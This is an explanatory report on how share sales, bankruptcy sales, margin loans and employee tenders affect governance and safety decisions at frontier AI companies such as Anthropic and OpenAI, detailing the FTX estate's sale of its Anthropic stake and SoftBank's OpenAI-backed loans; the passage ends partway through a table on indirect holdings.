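# What happens to the governance of frontier AI companies when large stakes change hands

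## What a share in an AI company does and does not control

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build the most capable AI systems. They fund their growth partly by selling shares. A bankruptcy estate has sold a large stake in one of these companies, employees and early backers have resold shares, and cloud and chip suppliers have bought stakes. The public has been able to trade Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. These companies also decide for themselves, within the law, when a model is safe enough to release, so a sale of shares is a matter of governance as well as finance. The question is whose decisions would change if someone bought a tenth of an AI company.

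The size of a stake in a company is a poor guide to the power that comes with it. When a large stake in an AI company changes hands, the staff who test models, the chief executive who approves releases and the directors who supervise the chief executive usually all keep their posts, at least at first. Anthropic said in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). But some investors get far more power. Two lenders to MPower Financing, a small company that finances international students, gained the right to name most of its board in a single rescue deal.

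### The parts of a share

A share is a bundle of rights that a company's charter and contracts can separate. The economic rights are claims on profits, dividends and sale proceeds, and they nearly always pass to the share's new holder. The voting rights count in the general vote, which covers matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of at least some directors. Voting rights usually pass to the new holder too, but a company can issue some shares with only economic rights and others with only voting rights.

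Anthropic has separated some voting power from economic rights. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, carry one vote each. Its Class N shares have the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. Most Class N holders are strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the company. A company owned by the co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors through another share that pays nothing.

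Some shares gain or lose votes when they change hands. Anthropic Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a stake that has no vote while Amazon or Google owns it gains one in such a sale. Contracts can also give a share's vote to someone other than its owner. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies in the agreements filed with the prospectus, under which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes shares that belong to charitable holders. Anthropic's employees get another class of stock that votes only on limited matters, and they lose it if they go to work for a rival.

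The right to fill a board seat belongs to a class of shares or to a named investor. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), before the listing common shareholders elected two of Anthropic's seven directors, holders of voting preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four. Someone who bought a tenth of the voting preferred shares would have had a tenth of the vote for one of the seven directors. When a contract gives a seat to a named investor, a later buyer of that investor's shares gets the seat only if the contract allows it.

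The law gives every shareholder a little information. Holders of stock in a Delaware corporation can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose, and some kinds of company must give their shareholders periodic reports. Any further information comes by agreement, and the person who receives it need not own much of the company. In the original design of Anthropic's trust, the trustees could request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, and the company could refuse on grounds such as customer confidentiality. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe these terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A board observer can attend meetings and see papers without owning shares, but cannot vote. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is an observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company.

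Vetoes come almost entirely from contracts, which outsiders often cannot read. For certain decisions, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required the consent of either 61% of the directors or the one director whom preferred shareholders had chosen. The list of those decisions was in an unpublished agreement, loops notes, so the public knew that a veto existed but not what it covered.

The MPower deal had most of these parts. *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives the terms. The two lenders already held 25.5% of the common stock and about $109 million of the company's debt. In return for new loans, they gained an option to convert their existing debt into shares, which would have raised their holding to about 85%. A separate governance agreement, which would not appear in the shareholder register, let them designate seven directors, a majority.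 It also required their consent for new shares, further borrowing, mergers, charter changes, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing.

### New shares and old shares

A buyer can get a tenth of a company in two ways. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells shares to the buyer, and the company receives nothing. In a primary issuance, the company creates new shares, sells them and keeps the money. For example, a hypothetical company has 900 shares, each worth $1 million and carrying one vote. Its founder holds 468 and an early backer holds the rest.

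| | Before | After a secondary sale of 90 shares | After a primary issuance of 100 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 468 (52%) | 468 (52%) | 468 (46.8%) |
| Early backer | 432 (48%) | 342 (38%) | 432 (43.2%) |
| Newcomer | none | 90 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| All shares | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cash to the company | none | none | $100 million |

The newcomer ends up with 10% either way. The founder keeps a majority in the secondary sale but loses it in the primary issuance, despite selling nothing, because the same 468 shares are now part of a larger total. This effect is called dilution. The founder's shares are still worth $468 million, because the company now has an extra $100 million in the bank, but the founder can no longer win every vote alone.

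Special rights tend to come with primary issuances, because the buyer negotiates with the company, which can offer a board seat, a veto or a supply contract in exchange for cash. In a secondary sale, the buyer negotiates with an existing holder, who can pass on only the rights they have, and often not all of them. A public listing can combine both routes. In Anthropic's listing, the company sold new shares while existing holders sold some of theirs and received the proceeds from those sales.

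A charter can protect one holder's voting power from dilution. Anthropic's Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares the company issues. The Class A holders together have the other 49.9%, so an investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have 4.99%.

### Where a safety decision is made

Sharma explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines what each model could do for cyberattackers before release, and that its assessment may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the company's risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. The board and the trust must both also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead with a model leans heavily on the argument that it adds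 little to the risk other developers' systems already pose.

OpenAI's sequence is similar. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone standing in for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee sits within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company.

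Ordinary shareholders have no place in either sequence. They elect some of the directors, the directors can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive decides on the release. Such indirect influence is slow, even for the bodies that these companies created to exert it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers. Trustees who disagreed would have to try to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Who has the final say on a release is also not always clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for the board to have the last word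 on a dangerous release.

The rules these people apply are mostly the company's own. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary and a "living document" in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing if safeguards fell behind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Amendments can also add checks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

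So an owner who wanted looser rules could get them without breaking any, by persuading the people who can rewrite them. Two constraints are harder to change. Parts of these frameworks have fed into legislation in California, New York and the European Union, which no shareholder can amend. The halting power of OpenAI's committee appears in a memorandum with California's attorney general as well as in the company's own documents.

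### The public benefit corporation

Company law limits what directors may do for a new owner or to keep one out. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI converted its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

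A public benefit company differs most clearly from an ordinary company when someone offers to buy it. Gadinis gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, it would have been "against their fiduciary duties to not sell to Elon" because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid this by letting directors consider who the buyer is.

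Gadinis described the ordinary duty in its strongest form. The Delaware rule, known as Revlon after a 1986 case, applies when directors sell control of a company. It requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Under that description, the rule governs how directors must sell more than whether they must.

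Until July 2026, no court had ruled on what the directors of a PBC owe shareholders in a sale of control. *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which arose from the MPower financing, was the first case to settle part of that question. Shareholders sued the committee of independent directors that had approved the deal, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for a less dilutive one. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. Directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", a phrase Gadinis quotes in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), but the statute requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, so a test built around price does not fit them. Cook left open whether courts might apply some other form of close scrutiny. He relied on a safe harbour in the statute, which protects directors who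 inform themselves and have no conflict of interest, unless their balancing decision is so poor that nobody of sound judgment would support it. The plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about students or the company's mission.

This freedom lets an AI company's directors turn away a rich bidder whom they do not trust with the technology. It also lets them bring in a buyer cheaply. For example, MPower's lenders could convert their debt at $2.25 a share, when the last funding round had valued a share at $15.50. The PBC form gives directors more discretion without specifying how they should use it, so who picks the directors matters more than it would in an ordinary company.

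The directors' duty to consider the public benefit is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit, so people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue on that ground. Shareholders can sue if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. At a company worth $500 billion, they would need about $10 billion of stock before a listing but only $2 million after it. They would still have to overcome the safe harbour, and a director's own shareholding does not by itself count as a conflict under the balancing rule. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its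 charter or bylaws require it.

Leaving PBC status is also easier than it once was. Delaware used to require a supermajority shareholder vote to convert into or out of PBC status, but it repealed that requirement in 2020, as Cooley notes, and the current statute sets no special vote. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* says that ordinary corporate law governs a PBC apart from a few special rules. Ordinarily, the board must propose a charter change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power must approve it. A charter can require more. Frazier and others cite Anthropic's, under which several parties must agree to changes in the governance structure. But this protection depends on the company's own charter, and a PBC without such terms could drop its public purpose once a new majority owner had persuaded the board.

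### How a new owner could affect safety

If the legal form leaves the choice to directors, and directors leave most release decisions to managers, a buyer has to influence one group or the other. There are six plausible ways to do this.

1. Votes. A large enough holder can replace directors and, through them, the chief executive. Where the founders hold a fixed majority of the general vote, as at Anthropic, buying shares on the market does not open this channel.

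2. Board seats. An investor may bargain for a director or an observer. A single director can be outvoted but hears about a delayed release early and can argue against the delay in the room.

3. Contracts. Vetoes over borrowing or new shares, rights to information and supply agreements can all constrain a company whose votes are safely in other hands.

4. Dependence on further money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed its prospectus, by the reckoning of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, against roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo found. A term like that need not mention safety to bear on it, because a postponed model earns nothing. Sharma suggests that boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, to learn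 whether using the safeguard would set off a financial crisis.

5. Employees' financial interests. Staff who own shares gain from a high price and from chances to sell. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An outside review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to a safety dispute, and the events alone cannot show how much the staff's shares weighed with them. They do show that a board can have the legal power to act and be unable to make its decision stick.

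6. Selection of who is allowed to buy. Companies use transfer restrictions, rules that limit who may receive shares or that require the company's consent, and they can cap a holding, as Anthropic's agreement with Amazon does at 12%. This channel operates before any sale takes place. A company that admits only investors who accept its approach to safety will see few quarrels with them afterwards, and that calm is weak evidence about what an unwelcome owner would do.

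## Forced sales: the FTX bankruptcy and shares pledged for loans

A company can choose its shareholders most easily when the seller wants to stay on good terms with it. But the administrators of a bankrupt shareholder's estate must sell its assets to pay creditors, and a lender who holds shares as collateral can sell them if the borrower defaults. Both care about the price and have little reason to care how the company tests its models.

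The clearest case is the sale of nearly 8% of Anthropic in 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### How FTX's stake came up for sale

FTX and its sister investment firm Alameda put $500 million into Anthropic in 2021, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024). This was a primary issuance, so Anthropic received the money. The investment began as an M-SAFE, a variant of the "simple agreement for future equity", under which an investor pays at once and receives shares later. By 2024 it had become Series B preferred stock, according to Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Clifton Bay, the FTX group company that held the shares, sold most of them under that agreement.

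FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Soon afterward, someone started a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, called *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*. One commenter pointed out that the answer depended almost entirely on Anthropic's governing documents, which were not public, and that FTX's shares might carry no votes.

The bankruptcy estate, the pool of everything the group owned when it failed, first tried to sell its Anthropic stake in 2023. It paused the sale that June, after potential bidders had spent months examining the investment. In February 2024 it asked the court to approve a procedure for selling the shares, which then amounted to about 7.84% of Anthropic. Cryptonewz reported that the estate wanted to time its sales around Anthropic's own fundraising. This made commercial sense for both, since a large sale of existing shares during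 a funding round would have competed for the same investors' money.

Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court approved the plan on 22 February. It let the estate sell "all or portions" of the stake at different times and by different means, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. David Adler, a lawyer who said he represented some of FTX's creditors, objected at the hearing, saying he wanted their rights preserved. The parties settled the objection by adding language about creditors' rights to the order. A lawyer for FTX told the court that the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

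### The rules of a bankruptcy sale

FTX's bankruptcy fell under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a failed company's managers manage its assets under a court's supervision. Section 363 allows them to sell property outside the ordinary course of business after giving notice and a court hearing. The managers owe their duty to the estate and the people with claims on it. The judge checks that they have a sound business reason for the sale, that interested parties have had a chance to object, and that the buyer is acting in good faith. If the court finds that the buyer acted in good faith, a later appeal will generally not undo the purchase.

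Anthropic's directors may weigh a buyer's character against the price, but the company's public benefit purpose did not bind FTX's estate, which was selling its own shares.

The duty to creditors strongly shaped the terms of the sale agreement, signed on 22 March 2024. Until the court gave final approval, the estate could keep looking for better offers. If an outsider offered more per share, the estate could cut the existing buyers' allocations to make room, starting with those paying least. All the buyers had agreed to pay the same price, about $30 a share, so if someone had offered $31 for 5 million of the shares already promised, each buyer would have lost about 17% of its allocation unless it raised its bid. The estate could also abandon the agreement if its directors decided that going ahead might conflict with their duties.

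The buyers took the shares "as is". They accepted that the estate might know things about Anthropic that it had not disclosed to them, and gave up the right to sue over any such omission. They also confirmed that they met the legal tests for wealthy or professional investors and had completed a questionnaire for bidders. None of their assurances in the agreement concerned AI safety.

### Which restrictions survived

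Buyers in bankruptcy usually want property "free and clear", meaning that nobody else has a claim on it. The court's order used that phrase, and the agreement defined the claims to be removed so broadly that they included rights of first refusal. Such a right lets the company or its existing shareholders buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. On its own, this language would have taken away most of Anthropic's say over who bought the stake.

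An exception in the agreement preserved any transfer restrictions in Anthropic's governing documents, which included its charter, its bylaws and a Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement. Each buyer also promised to be bound by those documents as if it had been an original signatory. The restrictions therefore applied to the estate's sale and would apply again if the buyers resold their shares. The paperwork for each purchase had to include any consent from Anthropic that the governing documents required, both to the transfer and to the buyer's admission as a shareholder.

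The agreement does not show how Anthropic's right of first refusal worked or whether anyone waived it. But outsiders bought the shares, so neither Anthropic nor its existing investors can have used the right to buy the whole stake.

Bankruptcy judges generally respect restrictions that bound the debtor before it failed, but some have refused to enforce a right of first refusal when it would deter bidders and leave creditors with less. A different estate might have resisted Anthropic's restrictions more strongly. FTX's estate and Anthropic appear to have cooperated from the start, so the court did not rule on whether Anthropic could turn away the highest bidder.

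### The buyers

The agreement lists 24 buyers, who together took 29,465,891 shares at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884 million.

| Buyer | Shares | Price paid | Part of this sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company | 16,664,167 | $500 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100 million | 11.3% |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45 million | 5.1% |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30 million | 3.4% |
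| Craig Falls | 666,667 | $20 million | 2.3% |
| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5 million | 0.6% |
| Eighteen others | 6,135,958 | $184 million | 20.8% |

ATIC belongs to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). Falls was head of quantitative research at Jane Street, a trading firm where FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, once worked, according to Unchained (2024). Some of the smaller buyers were charitable or mission-driven investors, such as the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Omidyar Network. Others were pooled vehicles run by Forge and Hiive, two marketplaces for private shares. The agreement lists those vehicles but not the investors in them.

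The estate sold the rest soon afterwards for $452.2 million, in a deal it disclosed in a filing on 31 May 2024, as BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* reported. The deal covered about 15 million shares at roughly $30 each, and the largest buyer, the venture capital fund G Squared, took 4.5 million, according to Bitcoinist. The two deals add up to about $1.34 billion, $836 million more than FTX had paid. Some creditors disputed the second sale as well, again over the proceeds rather than over who should own part of Anthropic. They argued that the shares should benefit FTX's customers, whose money, according to prosecutors, Bankman-Fried had used to buy them.

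The price implied a value of about $17 billion for the whole company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that investors were valuing it at $183 billion by September 2025. The estate gave up most of that rise because it had to repay creditors soon, and holding an unlisted AI company's shares for another year or two would have risked their money.

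The sales also broke up a large block of shares. FTX had held 7.84% of Anthropic, and Mubadala bought about 2.9%, by the January 2024 count. Even if the shares had carried votes or special rights, no single buyer would have inherited FTX's whole position.

### Votes and board seats

FTX's Anthropic shares probably carried no votes. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that FTX's "class B shares" had none, but did not explain how it knew. The agreement calls them Series B preferred stock, which identifies the funding round but not whether the shares vote. The report is consistent with what is known of Anthropic's structure before its listing, when holders of "voting preferred" shares elected one director, which suggests that other preferred shares had no such vote.

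The shares could have had no ordinary vote even though the buyers had to accept a Voting Agreement that Anthropic's investors had renewed in January 2024. Companies often ask all their preferred shareholders to sign such an agreement, which commonly settles how they will vote on directors and whether they must go along with a sale of the whole company. Holders with no ordinary vote may still get to vote where the law requires it, so Anthropic would have had reason to get their signatures.

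The sale agreement does not show whether the shares gained votes when FTX sold them. Anthropic's Class N shares generally do now when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer. If the 2024 charter had a similar rule for FTX's shares, Mubadala and the other buyers could have bought votes that FTX never had.

It also does not mention a board seat for FTX or any of the buyers. The buyers received "all of Seller's right, title and interest" in the shares. This would have transferred FTX's economic rights, but it could not create a board seat that did not already come with the shares. The buyers also became parties to Anthropic's Investors' Rights Agreement. Such agreements often give only holders above a certain size financial reports and the right to join later funding rounds. Mubadala may have held enough stock to qualify, but the Nathan Cummings Foundation, with $1 million of stock, may not have.

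If the shares did lack votes, the bankruptcy was much less dangerous for Anthropic's governance than it looked in November 2022. For more than a year, people whose only duty was to FTX's creditors held nearly 8% of the company. Without votes, they could wait, negotiate and sell, but they couldn't vote for whichever directors or merger promised the highest price.

### The exclusion of Saudi bidders

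On 22 March 2024, the day the estate signed the main agreement, CNBC reported that Anthropic had refused to let Saudi investors buy any of the stake. According to The Block (2024), one of CNBC's sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. Cryptonewz reported that Anthropic had not ruled out other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* also attributed the story to CNBC, so the evidence for the exclusion comes from one set of unnamed sources.

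The identity of the main buyer is firmer evidence because it appears in a signed contract, but it makes the reported reasoning harder to interpret. Anthropic apparently regarded one Gulf monarchy as a security risk, yet a fund owned by another bought $500 million of its shares from the estate. There may have been good grounds for the distinction, such as the countries' different relations with China or the United States, but Anthropic did not explain them publicly. It had no published standard that a bidder could have tried to meet or that an outsider could have used to check its consistency. Some eighteen months later, Anthropic sold new shares to Qatar's sovereign fund, as Bloomberg reported.

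Anthropic's simplest way to keep a bidder out was to withhold its consent, assuming its governing documents gave it that power over FTX's shares. The estate needed completed transfer papers to close each sale, so even a high bid would have been unlikely to succeed if Anthropic refused the buyer. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* also describes a reported right of the founders to challenge prospective investors, again based on unnamed sources.

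The right of first refusal was more expensive to use than a power to refuse consent, which costs nothing. Whoever used it would have had to match the unwanted buyer's offer, so stopping a purchase the size of Mubadala's would have taken $500 million. The company might have found other investors to pay, but the right is weakest when a company is short of cash.

Much of the selection probably happened before anyone needed either power. Bankers were seeking investors, and a bidder who knows that the company will object has little reason to spend months on due diligence. This saves effort, but a court record will show only who bought the shares and at what price, not which investors the bankers never approached. The US government can also review some foreign purchases, under powers separate from these contracts.

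### Anthropic after the sale

No public evidence connects any change in Anthropic's governance to the new shareholders. The schedule that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its board seats dates from 2023, before the sale. Anthropic restated its charter on 29 January 2024 and three of its main investor agreements the next day, days before the estate asked the court for permission to sell. The timing could mean that these changes were connected to the sale, but Anthropic was also raising money then, and funding rounds routinely require new versions of these documents.

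Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its safety framework in February 2026, almost two years after Mubadala's purchase. By then Anthropic had taken far larger sums from other investors and faced much stiffer competition, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a holder with about 3%, even with access to the board's papers.

The sale replaced one holder with dozens, and on the available evidence neither FTX nor the buyers could direct the company. Outsiders cannot establish whether any buyer had a side letter, a private contract that adds to an investor's ordinary rights, or what the buyers discussed with managers. Nobody can know how FTX would have behaved as a shareholder if it had survived.

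### When a lender takes the shares

A shareholder can lose a stake without going bankrupt, by defaulting on a margin loan. In a margin loan, the borrower pledges shares as collateral, and the lender can take and sell them if the borrower defaults. Until then, the borrower usually keeps the votes and the economic rights. If the shares fall too far in value, the lender can demand more collateral or early repayment, and failing to meet that demand is itself a default.

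In the United States, a lender can usually sell the collateral without going to court, as long as the sale is commercially reasonable. It keeps enough of the proceeds to cover the debt and returns any surplus to the borrower. The sale does not require a public hearing, list of buyers or deadline for objections, all of which the FTX sale had, so the company whose shares are being sold depends more on its transfer restrictions. These ordinarily bind the lender as they bound the borrower, so careful lenders try to get the company's agreement before lending.

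In the spring of 2026, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, began seeking a $10 billion loan against its shares in OpenAI. It proposed a two-year term with an optional third year, at an interest rate of about 7.9%, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake*. SoftBank's total commitment to OpenAI would give it about 13% of the company, worth some $110 billion on paper, so the loan would be less than a tenth of the value of its stake.

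Even so, lenders hesitated. OpenAI's latest funding round had valued the company at $852 billion, but its shares did not trade on an exchange, so a lender who had to sell them quickly might not get that price. In May, SoftBank cut its loan target to as little as $6 billion, as The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026) reported. By June the talks had stalled, according to The American Bazaar's *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing* (2026).

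SoftBank revived the loan by guaranteeing that lenders could claim the difference from SoftBank itself if the pledged shares were worth less than the debt, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026). The final loan, which SoftBank signed on 5 August 2026 with lead arrangers including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Apollo, was for $10 billion over two years. A large fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares could require the borrower to add cash or repay early, according to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's disclosure.

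Only the loan backed by OpenAI shares would give SoftBank's lenders a direct claim on its stake. SoftBank also borrowed $40 billion for OpenAI through a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until the borrower finds longer-term money, without pledging collateral. In September 2026 it arranged a further $11.87 billion from around 20 banks to support the investment. *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (Business Standard, 2026) describes these two loans separately from the share-backed one.

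If SoftBank defaulted, its lenders could recover $10 billion by selling about 1.2% of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. But lenders are most likely to seize the shares after a sharp fall in their value, when it would take more of them to cover the same debt. If OpenAI had lost 80% of its value, the lenders would need to sell nearly 6% of the company, provided that SoftBank had pledged that much. A new shareholder would then arrive when OpenAI was weakest and most in need of money.

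The buyer of those shares would still not control the board, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. The buyer also would not automatically get any rights SoftBank had negotiated as an investor. Published accounts of the loan do not establish whether OpenAI has already agreed to accept the lenders as shareholders, or whether it could reject the buyer they chose.

The guarantee makes a seizure less likely, because SoftBank has other assets, including a large holding in the chip designer Arm. It would be least useful in a crisis that hit SoftBank and OpenAI together. By November 2026 SoftBank valued its OpenAI holding at $99.6 billion, and the company's profits and capacity to borrow increasingly depended on it, as Singh argues in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*

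Pledged shares can also matter to safety long before a default. SoftBank has been buying its stake in OpenAI with borrowed money. On 1 July 2026 it drew $10 billion from its bridge loan and invested the same amount in OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A shareholder that borrows to buy shares needs them to hold their value, and it benefits from a stock market listing that makes them easier to sell or borrow against. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the following Monday, Business Standard reported. Other AI executives were calling for a slowdown at the same time, so Altman's decision may not have been the main cause. If OpenAI held back a model long enough to reduce its valuation, the loan terms could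 require SoftBank to find cash quickly, which would give SoftBank a strong reason to press for the release.

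## Employee share sales, pooled vehicles and other private resale

SoftBank bought part of its OpenAI stake from employees. In December 2024 it arranged to pay $210 a share to about 400 current and former employees, as Goldman (2024) reported. The next year it bought another $1 billion of employee shares, according to Fortune (2025). AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which staff at unlisted companies cannot sell on a public market. They usually sell through a tender offer, an organised secondary sale in which many holders may sell at one set price.

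### How a tender offer works

The company's managers usually find the buyers and agree a price with them, often the price of a recent funding round. Anthropic planned its 2026 tender at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the figure it was discussing with new investors at the same time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). But OpenAI's autumn 2025 tender valued the company at $500 billion, a few months after a primary issuance had valued it at $300 billion. Employees generally have no part in these negotiations and can either accept the price or keep their shares.

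The company also decides who may sell and how much. Fortune reported that in OpenAI's 2025 tender, current and former employees could sell if they had worked at the company for at least two years, but outside investors could not.

Employees then have a few weeks to decide whether to sell. If they offer more shares than the buyers want, the company typically scales back each employee's sale proportionally. The company must also approve the transfers, since its transfer restrictions apply even to its own tender, and anyone with a right of first refusal must waive or use it. The company then enters the buyers in its share register, and the employees get their money.

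Whether votes change hands depends on what employees sell. In an early OpenAI tender, at a valuation of about $27 billion, staff sold "profit units", which Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future profits. The buyers got economic rights but probably no say over directors. An ordinary common share keeps its vote when an employee sells it to a fund, unless the company requires the buyer to give up the vote. The funds that bought from Anthropic's staff in 2026 may therefore have gained a small part of the vote for the two directors whom common shareholders then elected, but Anthropic has not published the terms.

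### The largest tenders

OpenAI first planned to let staff sell about $6 billion of shares in 2025, then raised the limit to $10.3 billion. The buyers were SoftBank, Dragoneer, Thrive Capital, T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*, which relays a CNBC report. But staff sold only $6.6 billion before the tender closed in October. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, calls it the largest tender on record at a private company. More than 600 people reportedly took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and everyone else would have received roughly $8 million on average.

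Anthropic's staff were also reluctant to sell. Investors wanted $6 billion of shares but got less because many employees preferred to wait for the listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, which relays Bloomberg's report. The final amount and the buyers' names are not public. Smalera (2026) describes the buyers as a "curated syndicate", meaning a group the company had picked.

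Employees who waited to sell did very well. Within days of the tender's close in April 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A month later, prices on the Forge marketplace implied a valuation of over $1 trillion. The listing in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Although these sales were large for the sellers, they involved a small share of each company. OpenAI's staff sold about 1.3% of the company at the tender price, and Anthropic's sold less than 1.7%.

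### Pooled vehicles, forward contracts and tokens

A company can choose which investors buy shares in a tender offer, but many others want to buy. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026, buyers in the private market were seeking far more Anthropic shares than OpenAI shares. An investor the company rejects can try to buy an indirect claim on the shares instead.

An investor can hold an indirect claim on a company's shares through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that holds shares for a pool of investors. Another kind of indirect claim is a forward contract, in which a shareholder takes money now and promises to deliver shares later, perhaps after a listing. A third is a tokenised share, a digital token that a seller says will track the value of the company's stock. A company uses its share register to determine who may vote, so an end investor's legal position differs considerably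 from a shareholder's.

| What the investor buys | Registered holder | Who votes | What the investor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, with the company's approval | The investor | The investor, if the shares have votes | A shareholder's rights against the company |
| An interest in an SPV | The SPV | Usually the SPV's manager | The SPV's own terms, against the SPV or its manager |
| A forward contract | The original shareholder, until delivery | The original shareholder, unless the contract says otherwise | The promise to deliver shares or their value |
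| A token | Whoever owns the underlying shares, if there are any | That owner | The token's terms, against whoever issued it |

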